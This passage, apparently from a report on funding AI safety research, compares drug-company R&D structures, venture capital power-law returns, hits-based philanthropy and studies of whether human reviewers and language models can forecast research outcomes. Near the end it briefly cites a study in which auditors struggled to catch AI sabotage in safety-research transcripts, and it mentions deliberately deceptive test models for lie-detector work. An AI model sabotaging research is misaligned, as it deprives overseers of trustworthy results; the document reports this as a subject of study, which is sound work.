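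Broader comparisons favor neither large companies nor small ones. BCG, a consultancy, reported in 2025 that large companies had originated 17 of the 20 best-selling drugs in 2003 but only seven in 2023. These figures leave out the thousands of small companies that failed, so they don't show that small companies do better research. BCG found no evidence that companies relying more on outside research were more productive, and buying a drug that was ready for trials cost about as much as developing one. It also praised Forest Laboratories, which had no research department of its own and spent $340 million on each new drug in 2013, against an industry average of $2.5 billion. But Forest had the highest productivity in the industry that year, and the top company in such a ranking has usually benefited from luck as well as skill.

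### Applying these structures to safety research

A safety organization could easily set up units like GSK's. The three-year review would be harder, because a board would have to compare, say, an interpretability team with a team working on scalable oversight. GSK's boards also had to rely on judgement, because they decided before they knew which drugs worked. But unlike a safety organization, GSK could later check that judgement against trial results.

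Barron's grid suggests that a safety board could instead assess whether a team identified the test most likely to prove its agenda wrong, ran that test early, and forecast its experimental results accurately. Useful board members would include a researcher with a rival agenda and an engineer from a company that might have to use the method. The board could learn which teams to trust with money but not which agendas matter, because a careful and honest team can be working on something useless. Someone would still have to set each agenda's share of the budget on other grounds.

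Chorus offers a different model, in which a small group runs early tests for many agendas and has no stake in any of them. Harvard Business Review suggests, as a rule of thumb, that this makes sense when the early stage costs between a fiftieth and a fifth as much as the late stage, 20 to 40% of projects pass it, and 70 to 90% of those then succeed.

The gate plan for a lie detector gives an idea of how a safety agenda would fare. Its first two stages take 7 person-months and the last two take 96, a ratio of about 1 to 14. With the pass rates assumed earlier, 35% of agendas would pass the first two gates. Both figures are within the range. But only 30% of the survivors would pass the next gate, the blind test on larger models, so too many weak methods would be passing the early tests.

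The remedy would be to run the blind test earlier, which requires reducing the work it takes. If 18 of its 24 person-months go into preparing the models that lie, and ten teams share those models, the work per team falls to about 8 person-months. The testing group would have to prepare new models from time to time, because teams would gradually learn the old ones.

Shared test models and interpretability software resemble a platform because one investment serves many projects. If a tool costs 40 to build and cuts the cost of each project from 10 to 4, it saves money overall once seven projects have used it. A drug company would recover the money from sales, but a safety organization usually gives its tools away, so a funder has to pay for them directly and count other groups' use of them as a benefit.

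Such a tool may also bring the risk of a platform, depending on the assumptions behind it. Software that only records a model's internal activity is useful under almost any theory of how models work, but translating this activity into a list of concepts relies on the assumption that the model represents concepts in a particular way. If that assumption is wrong, all the projects that use the translation may fail together, however different they look. A funder can reduce this risk by funding a few projects that work from the raw recordings.

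Even sincere staff may keep a single-agenda group going for too long, since *b* in Guedj and Scharfstein's model can also stand for optimism about the work. The simplest precaution is to fund groups with several agendas, because their leaders can drop one without losing their jobs. However, a leader who likes one agenda may give the others too few resources.

A funder that wants to support a single-agenda group can instead reduce what the group loses by stopping. BCG recommends funding some risky drug research through units that last two or three years, and planning where the staff will go if their unit closes. A safety funder could promise a year's salary to any team that reports a clear negative result and ends its agenda. In the example above, a promise worth 12 to the managers would cancel the *b* of 12 and raise the point at which they stop from a 10% chance of success back to 20%. Much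 of the money would still be useful, because the researchers could spend the year starting something better. The promise should cover only what they would otherwise lose, because a larger one would give them a reason to abandon good agendas too.

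## Investment returns: venture capital and hits-based funding of safety research

Venture capitalists fund many of the small companies described in the previous section, and they expect most of them to fail. A venture fund buys shares in young companies and gets its money back when a larger company buys one or when one lists on the stock market. Investors call either event an exit, and a single exit can repay the whole fund. Some funders of AI safety research follow the same reasoning and back projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to justify the rest.

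### How unequal are venture returns?

In *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (2015), Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz reports that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. His data came from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, and covered hundreds of funds since 1985. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports a similar pattern. More than half of the companies in its sample lost money for their investors, while about 6% produced roughly half of the gross returns.

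Start-ups raise money in rounds, beginning with a small "seed" round followed by Series A, B, C and so on. Before each round, investors look at what the company has achieved and decide whether to continue. This gives them the option to stop, which is described in the section on economic models. Correlation Ventures, another investor, collected data on more than 21,000 rounds from 2004 to 2013. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports that 65% of these rounds returned less than the amount invested, and 4% returned at least ten times that amount.

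Later data from the same firm show how the pattern changes as companies mature. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) used 8,603 rounds in US companies that had exited or closed by the end of 2019. The table gives returns as multiples of the money invested.

| Round | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
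|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 125 |
| Series A | 0 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 20 | 78 |
| Series B | 0.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 11 | 36 |
| Series C and later | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 20 |

At least three-quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the best 1% returned about 125 times their cost or more. These figures leave out more than half of the rounds in the database, for which Correlation Ventures had only estimated returns.

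### The arithmetic of power-law returns

The usual model for power-law returns is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project returns more than *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*a*

Here *m* is the smallest possible return, and a lower exponent *a* means more extreme results. If *a* is above 1, the top fraction *q* of projects produces this share of the total:

*q*^((*a* − 1)/*a*)

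In a Pareto distribution, a project is in the top fraction *q* if it returns more than *m* × *q*^(−1/*a*), and the average return above any threshold is the threshold times *a*/(*a* − 1). The top projects therefore return on average *q*^(−1/*a*) times as much as all projects do. Multiplying by *q*, their share of the projects, gives the formula.

| Exponent *a* | Share of total from the top 10% | Share from the top 1% | Median project as a share of the average |
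|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 53% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 71% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 84% |

The Horsley Bridge figures correspond to a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.2. The match is rough, because many start-ups return nothing and a Pareto distribution does not include zero.

Levine calculates that a fund with average results would collect about $206 million before fees if it put $5 million into each of 20 companies, an annual return of around 10%. The fund would own an average of 0.8 of the biggest winners, which would bring in almost $100 million of that total, or about 25 times their cost. Turning down one of these winners would therefore lose the fund about $120 million in profit, compared with the $5 million it loses by backing a failure.

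The number of investments matters for a venture fund, as the number of candidates does for a drug portfolio, because a small fund may have no big winners. If each investment has an independent 4% chance of returning ten times its cost, a fund with 20 investments will have 0.8 such winners on average, but a 44% chance of having none. With 100 investments, the chance of having none falls to 2%.

Small samples also give misleading averages. At an exponent of 1.2, a sample of 20 projects has an 82% chance of containing none of the top 1%, and its average is then typically about half the true average. Samples that include at least one of the top 1% have an average about three times the true one. A funder who reviews 20 grants will therefore usually underestimate the program and occasionally overestimate it by a lot.

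Avoiding failures still has some value, as long as it doesn't screen out winners. The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investors, published an argument that a 10% reduction in failures meaningfully raises a portfolio's returns. In Levine's fund, 13 of the 20 companies return less than they cost. If a tenth of those 13 returned their full cost instead, the fund would gain at most $6.5 million, and that assumes all 13 would otherwise have lost everything. Finding 10% more of the biggest winners would bring in almost $10 million.

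The best funds in Dixon's data did well mainly because their successes were larger. Among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was almost 70 times in great funds and around 20 times in good ones. Great funds also lost money on more of their investments than good funds did. But the worst funds lost money often too, so a high failure rate is no evidence that a funder is taking the right risks.

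### Letting one champion decide

Large venture firms often let one enthusiastic partner approve a risky investment. Malenko and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest investors in US start-ups, and 35 replied. For seed investments, 60% let a single partner invest even if the others disagreed, and another 30% allowed it unless someone vetoed it. At the next stage, 20% let a single partner decide, and for mature companies most firms wanted a majority or unanimous vote.

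This could make sense under their model, in which each partner judges a different feature of a company, such as its team or its market, and the company's value is the sum of its features. If feature values follow a power law, a very large sum usually comes from one enormous feature and several ordinary ones. For example, a company whose five features are worth 100, 2, 2, 1 and 1 is worth more than twice as much as one with five features worth 8 each. But a majority of partners would reject the first company and accept the second.

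Malenko and colleagues give a numerical example with five partners and an exponent of 1.7. In it, the chance that at least one of 25 investments returns ten times its cost is 56% if one vote is enough, 20% with a majority rule and 15% with unanimity. They note that the example exaggerates the difference by assuming that the partners' opinions are independent. The survey covers how firms vote but doesn't measure whether champion voting earned them more. *Catching outliers*, the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, reports that the firms say they use the rule to catch outliers.

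Champion voting works badly if partners push pet projects, and in that case rules that require more agreement perform better in the model. Venture firms can partly correct for this because a partner whose favorites keep failing visibly loses the firm's money. A safety funder can use the same voting rule, but because its grants have no market returns, a poor champion could keep approving them for years before anyone noticed.

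Some safety funders already give individuals this power. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) describes how the funding platform gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute. This is fast and lets experts support people a committee has never heard of.

The same rule is dangerous for projects that could do harm. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If one vote is enough, the project has a 41% chance of being funded, compared with less than 1% under majority rule. The version with a veto suits safety research better, provided that reviewers may veto a project only because it could do harm, not because they find it unpromising.

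### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applied the venture capital argument to philanthropy. He argued that the organization should support even projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit is large enough. On this view, a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

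Karnofsky gave three reasons to expect the best grants to be risky. First, philanthropists have occasionally achieved enormous effects with long shots, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists don't need to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide public, so they can support ideas too early or too unpopular for companies and governments. Third, dividing money among projects with very uncertain outcomes resembles venture investing.

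The historical cases show that hits happen, but not how many grants fail for each hit. Karnofsky also pointed out that the examples concerned the size of the effects, not whether they were good. Later that year Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often such grants succeed and offered $1,500 to whoever would carry it out.

In the essay, Karnofsky acknowledged that a funder looking for neglected ideas can't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, and will often rely on friends who share its outlook. Such a funder will look overconfident and badly informed to outsiders, and he accepted that it may be both. He proposed safeguards that include studying a field deeply, disclosing personal ties, looking for the best counterarguments, and considering the worst plausible result of a grant as well as the best. These should improve decisions,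 but a funder can't use them afterwards to determine which decisions were right.

### Are trained researchers a hit?

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave about $400 million in 2025, more than two-thirds of the total for all listed funders. That $400 million includes grants for technical safety research, which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 such grants. The chief executive writes that the organization has no single theory of how to make AI go well and describes its approach as "spreading our bets".

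The letter's main example of a hit in AI safety is MATS, a training program for safety researchers. Students started it as a side project, and Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains several groups of about 100 people a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The chief executive disclosed being married to a MATS employee.

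This is impressive growth from a small grant, but the number of trained researchers is a surrogate endpoint. MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, and people that talented and motivated might have entered the field anyway. If 50 of every 80 alumni in safety work would have entered the field without the program, it added 30. MATS could estimate its effect on careers by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. This would not show whether the extra researchers reduced any risk, which depends on what they work on and whether developers use it.

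Measuring success by influence has the same weakness. A former grantee who advises a government or leads a team at an AI company has more power both to reduce risk and to increase it through bad advice. A funder who counts such positions as successes assumes the advice is good.

### Looking back at old grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), by an independent researcher, is one of the few public reviews of individual safety grants. It covers two rounds of grants from a fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, all made at least two years before the review.

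| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere relied mostly on brief internet searches and left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The largest share of the money went to projects about which Sempere found very little. Some of those grantees turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

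Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, but suggested that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The review can't show whether it was, because it judged each grant against that grant's own aims. If returns follow a power law, the fund's success depends mainly on whether any of the six best grants was enormously valuable, and a category such as "more successful than expected" could include both a workshop that went slightly better than planned and a breakthrough.

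One of those six grants paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. Average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the grant's real value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which is hard to measure.

Later reviews have mostly examined how funders choose grants. This is useful, but a well-reasoned portfolio can still have no hits. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the Long-Term Future Fund to donors after about ten days of researchers' work. It found that the fund's basic selection process was good but that its written reasons for grants needed improvement. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, with new managers. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the new fund in about early 2027, once it has a record to review (*Effective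 Altruism Funds*).

### Later funding in place of exits

Manifund has tried to measure its hits as a venture investor would. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of the whole program. The leading example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Manifund's experts gave it $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus merged into a new organization, Resolution, in 2026, and Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

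Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million. Dividing this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a 53-fold return. On this basis, Manifund's stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on the whole program.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant, the stake is worth less than the program cost. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which reduces the fraction of a start-up that earlier investors own each time it issues shares to new ones. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in a round each year from 2024 to 2026, dilution would have cut the value of Manifund's stake to $3.9 million.

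A deeper problem is that the size of a grant doesn't measure what the research is worth. Investors who buy shares expect to get more money back and lose their own money if they are wrong, so the price they pay reflects what they think the company is worth. A $160 million grant is the amount a donor will spend on research. If grants were counted as returns, a wasteful project that kept attracting donors would count as a great success.

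Venture investors also use later funding rounds as an early sign of success. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the same sign in its study of over 8,000 deals that one firm considered. But later investors can be wrong too, as they were about Axovant (see the previous section). A trial exposed that mistake, but there will be no comparable test of Resolution's value.

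Later grants are also less independent of earlier ones than they look. IESE Business School (2019) describes a study by Nanda, Samila and Sorenson of 46,013 venture investments. They concluded that early success contributes more to later success than skill at choosing companies does, partly because a good record gives a firm access to better deals. A first grant can likewise make a second one easier to get. If one funder supplies most of the money in a field, its later grants may mostly repeat its earlier judgement.

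Resolution's grant is staged, but its conditions don't depend on research results. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. These conditions only protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use.

Safety funders who paid only for quick results could neglect difficult agendas, much as venture capital moved away from complex technologies when early tests became cheaper. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that investors responded to the cheaper tests by giving small sums to more start-ups and abandoning more of them. Complex technologies, where first experiments are expensive and reveal little, became a smaller share of their investments.

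### Is safety research a hits business?

Nobody has shown that the value of safety research follows a power law. Citations are spread very unequally across papers, but they measure attention rather than value. Even if someone could measure the value of 25 finished projects, an estimated power-law exponent of 1.5 would have a 95% range from about 0.9 to 2.1. The best tenth of projects would produce nearly all of the value if the exponent were 0.9, but only 30% if it were 2.1. *How much does performance differ between people?* sensibly recommends asking how unequal results are instead of treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property.

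Hits-based funding may suit some kinds of safety work better than others. A new method that developers can apply to every model could be worth thousands of ordinary papers. But where safeguards complement one another, an outstanding one can't make up for a failed one, so the weakest deserves more attention.

Some safety projects could also make things worse by speeding up dangerous capabilities, publishing information that helps attackers, or giving a developer false confidence in an unsafe system. A grant that costs 5 and has a 10% chance of producing 100 has an expected gain of 5. If it also has a 3% chance of causing harm worth 200, it has an expected loss of 1. A venture investor's records would leave out most of that harm, because limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. Backing more long shots of this kind would increase the expected loss.

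Defenders of hits-based giving have good replies to some of these objections. Karnofsky's method already asks funders to consider the worst plausible case. It also doesn't depend on an exponent as low as 1.2, since even at 2 the best tenth of projects produces more than 30% of the total value. Funders who wait for strong evidence can also miss the time when a project needs their money. In 2019 nobody could have proved that MATS, a summer program with five students, would become a major source of safety researchers, and by the time the evidence existed, it no longer needed a first funder.

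Some hits also produce better evidence of success than a larger budget. Manifund gave Neuronpedia, which makes interpretability software, its first $2,500, and reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the software. Use by other researchers shows that the software is worth having, but not that it has made any AI system safer.

These replies support making many small, early grants for unproven ideas. They are weaker support for a funder's claim that its portfolio has already paid off. A funder could make that claim more credible by writing down before each grant what would count as a hit, and later asking outsiders to judge all the grants, including the forgotten ones, against those descriptions.

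A safety funder could also track the applicants it rejected. The venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies that it turned down. If a funder's worst mistakes are rejections of projects that go on to succeed, it won't find them by reviewing only the grants it made.

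## Tests of expert judgement: can reviewers pick the projects that will succeed?

A funder can test its reviewers' judgement by tracking the applicants it turned down. Researchers have run larger tests of this kind on medical grants, start-ups and drug trials, and since 2025 they have tested language models' judgement as well as people's. The results matter for every allocation method, because gates, fixed shares and venture-style bets all rely on somebody's opinion of which projects are promising.

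### Grant scores and later citations

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score each application for research funding. The agency converts the scores to percentiles, with 0 the best, and mostly funds applications in that order. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the percentiles of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers that followed. Grants scored one standard deviation worse, about 10 points, had 15% fewer citations, after allowing for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. So the panels had learned something from the proposal that was not in the applicant's record.

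In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The correlation between score and citations was only about 0.09. A funder using the scores to choose between a grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations would pick the more cited one 54% of the time. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

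These two analyses are compatible. Citations vary so much that a difference in score can shift the average noticeably but tell us little about any one grant. In Li and Agha's sample, the median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291. The scores rank grants weakly but still have some value. The slope that Fang and colleagues report implies that funding the better-scoring half of their grants, instead of a random half, would raise average citations by about 45, or roughly 15%.

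Leaving out the lower-scoring grants also weakens the correlation automatically. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts much less among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. If score and outcome have a correlation of *ρ* among all applicants, the correlation among those above a cut-off is

*r* = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

where *u* is the standard deviation of scores among the selected applicants divided by the standard deviation among all of them. For the top 20% of a normal distribution, *u* is about 0.47, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.26. Working backwards, 0.09 among the top fifth would mean about 0.19 among all applicants.

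Nobody has measured that wider correlation directly. Both analyses cover only funded grants, because an applicant who gets no money may publish less for that reason alone.

### Do reviewers agree with each other?

Agreement between reviewers is easier to study than accuracy because it can be measured without knowing how the projects turned out. It also limits how accurate the reviewers can be. If reviewers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is the square of each one's correlation with the truth. Reviewers whose scores are unrelated therefore can't be accurate, unless their errors tend to go in opposite directions.

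Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals.

Reviewers for other funders agree more closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals to a European Union program, each scored by three people. Each score typically differed from the proposal's average by 5.4 points out of 100. Reviewers therefore agreed closely overall, but a difference of that size is enough to change the result for a proposal near the cut-off.

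Choosing a different kind of reviewer is unlikely to solve the problem of disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and found that most of the effects were small.

Reviewers can also agree for bad reasons. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about 4.5 percentile points. Random assignment makes it unlikely that specialists gave lower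 scores because they received worse proposals. The researchers didn't follow the projects' outcomes, so the experiment can't show that marking down novel ones was a mistake.

Specialists are harsh reviewers, so if a safety funder sends each proposal to experts on that proposal's agenda, an agenda with many qualified critics may score worse than one that few people understand. The funder can reduce this problem by giving each reviewer proposals from several agendas and comparing only scores from the same reviewer.

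### Weak proposals and strong ones

Scientists often say that reviewers can spot weak proposals but can't rank strong ones. The NIH data support the second claim, except for the proposals with the very best scores. Fang and colleagues found that grants with a percentile of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, but that percentiles from 3 to 20 hardly distinguished grants by citations. Li and Agha likewise found that the grants with the best scores produced many more of the most highly cited papers.

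There is less evidence than people assume that reviewers agree on which proposals are weak. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81 to 82% of poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of top-scoring ones. Much of that gap could appear even if reviewers chose at random. If two reviewers each approved a random fifth of all applications, each would agree with 80% of the other's rejections and only 20% of the other's approvals. The reviewers' scores also differed more on the poorer applications than on the top-scoring ones.

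Li and Agha found no sign that scores helped to screen out papers with few citations, after accounting for the applicant's record. But their sample included only grants that NIH had funded, so it provides little evidence about truly bad proposals. A panel can presumably recognize an experiment with no control group, but nobody knows how many good projects it rejects along with the bad ones.

### Start-ups and drug trials

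Experts predict success better in some fields than in others. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), Scott, Shu and Lubynsky asked 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives to rate 537 new ventures from short written summaries, without meeting the founders. The ratings helped predict success among ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but the researchers found no such skill in consumer web services and business software. The experts did not need to know the particular industry to be accurate as a group.

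One explanation is that a summary of a medical device can include evidence that the device works, while a website's success depends on users' tastes and the founders' later decisions. If so, reviewers of safety research should judge proposals that report a pilot experiment more accurately than those that only argue for a new direction.

The people who know a project best are not necessarily good at predicting its result. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators to estimate the chance that their own new trials would succeed. The table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

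| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment works on the main measure | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruits as many patients as planned | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| The trial finishes on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

On the scientific question, the investigators did no better than someone who always said 50%. But when one trial succeeded and another didn't, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time. With the same ability to rank trials and no overconfidence, their Brier score would be about 0.20, assuming normal distributions. A funder who keeps records of past forecasts could correct most of the overconfidence. Only 17% of the investigators replied, so the rest may be better or worse at forecasting.

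Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong (2019) trained a machine-learning model to predict drug approvals. Given one drug that was approved and one that wasn't, the model ranked the approved drug higher 78% of the time for drugs in Phase II and 81% for drugs in Phase III. Its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the investigators', because it could use trial results and the sponsor's record, while they had to forecast before their trials produced any results. The model also needed the outcomes of several thousand past programs to learn from.

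### Language models as forecasters of research

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, and the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time.

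That comparison is weaker than it looks because the gap is only seven pairs, which could easily be luck. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, scored 60%. The untrained model was also better than its score suggests, because Wen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model changed it when they swapped the order of the ideas. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule.

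Newer models predict results well without special training when an experiment has a clear score. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five models on 269 small experiments. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the results. It was much less accurate on some tasks than on others, and every model underestimated large changes. The study had no human forecasters for comparison.

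*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made the most direct comparison with people. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same research problems and let them choose experiments one after another, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, so it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. In the runs Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best humans were still better at telling a real improvement from noise.

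Choosing well among one's own ideas may be harder. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers, forecast the results and ranked the proposals. The forecasts beat a simple base rate, but the experiment each model ranked highest was not measurably better than the one it had proposed first.

Outside AI research, the results vary by field. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) found that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the effects in 70 US survey experiments and were at least as good as those of human forecasters. In physics, chemistry and biology, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that models from 2025 and earlier got 14 to 26% of 405 questions right, compared with about 20% for experts.

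The experts in *SciPredict* were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered easy. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their stated confidence. For a funder, knowing which predictions to trust matters more than average accuracy, because it shows which experiments are worth paying for. Newer models may have closed the gap, but nobody has repeated the test on them.

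### Did the models already know the answers?

A model can appear to predict a result that it read during training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help, because the knowledge still affects its forecasts even when the model doesn't mention it. *WorldReasoner* (2026) warns that tests that include events from before the end of a model's training data can substantially overstate its ability. Testers can't always check that date. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that the developer of Qwen3, its main model, has not documented when the training data end.

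| Study | Protection against leaks | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | At least one idea in each pair was newer than the training data; the system also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects | Low, but the unpublished set had only 35 ideas |
| Bansal and colleagues | None reported | High, since the tasks come from old public competitions |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | New tasks that they have not released | Low |
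| Kanke | Papers from August and September 2026, and new experiments | Low |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Separate check on studies that were not public when training ended | Low |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Papers from after March 2025, with web search turned off | Low, and a leak would only have raised the models' poor scores |

Leaks therefore can't explain all of the models' success. The *TasteVal* result is the strongest evidence that a model can outperform experts at choosing experiments, and it comes from problems whose solutions can be scored quickly and reliably.

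### From experimental results to reduced risk

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without that score on four of their problems, telling them that a hidden measure existed but not how it worked. The efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop is not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts could see the score. Still, safety researchers normally work without a visible measure and have to guess what they should be measuring.

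Safety experiments are hard to forecast even when their results are clear. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), both researchers and AI models often failed to predict the results of six such experiments.

Funders should ask reviewers of a safety agenda for two separate estimates, one of how likely the project is to pass its test and one of how likely a method that passes is to work on much more capable systems. Suppose two reviewers each give the lie detector from the earlier gate plan an 80% chance of passing its blind test. One thinks a detector that passes has a 50% chance of working on much more capable systems, and the other thinks 5%. Their overall estimates are 40% and 4%. The blind test will help check the 80% estimate, but not the estimates that differ tenfold.

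The grant studies had a milder version of this problem, since they used citations as a proxy for scientific value. In safety research, even a reviewer with an excellent record of judging experiments may be no better than others at choosing research agendas.

### Making use of weak judgement

The simplest improvement is to average several reviewers' scores. Suppose each reviewer's scores correlate 0.2 with the outcome and 0.3 with each other reviewer's scores. The formula for combining tests then gives a correlation with the outcome of 0.30 for the average of five reviewers, 0.33 for ten, and at most 0.37 for any number of reviewers, so about five give most of the benefit. Language models are cheap extra reviewers, but ten copies of one model will share most of their errors, so a funder should prefer different models and combine their scores with those of human reviewers.

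Averaging reviewers' scores favors proposals that nobody dislikes, which is why some venture firms let one champion decide. There is little evidence that this works for research. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical grants and found that those with better average scores were cited more, but found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. Only 11% of applications were funded, so the sample would have missed most proposals that one reviewer loved and the others rejected. In Li and Agha's data, about 1% of funded grants had percentiles worse than 50. These were usually funded because NIH staff made an exception, and they did better than their scores suggested. That fits better with letting champions make rare exceptions than with giving every reviewer a free choice.

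If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder can draw lots among them. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that NIH then choose among these at random or by its own priorities. *Research Funding* makes the wider case for such a modified lottery, and New Zealand's Health Research Council uses one for its Explorer Grants. In the NIH data, drawing lots within the top group would give up the 15% gain in citations from ranking it, but it would save reviewers time. Novel proposals that passed the first review would also no longer lose points for being novel.

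Among strong proposals, panels seem able only to recognize a few exceptional ones, so a better version of the lottery would fund those directly. With 100 proposals and money for 20, a safety funder might reject 50 as unsound or potentially harmful, fund the three that nearly every reviewer put at the top, and draw 17 from the remaining 47. It could run this lottery without a measure of reduced risk. Because only chance would separate the applicants who won the draw from those who lost, the funder could later compare the two groups to learn how its money affected their careers and technical output.

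Lotteries suit small grants much better than whole agendas. A funder that picked two of four agendas by lottery could lose an entire kind of work. A funder should first divide its budget by premise, then draw lots among the small projects within each share.

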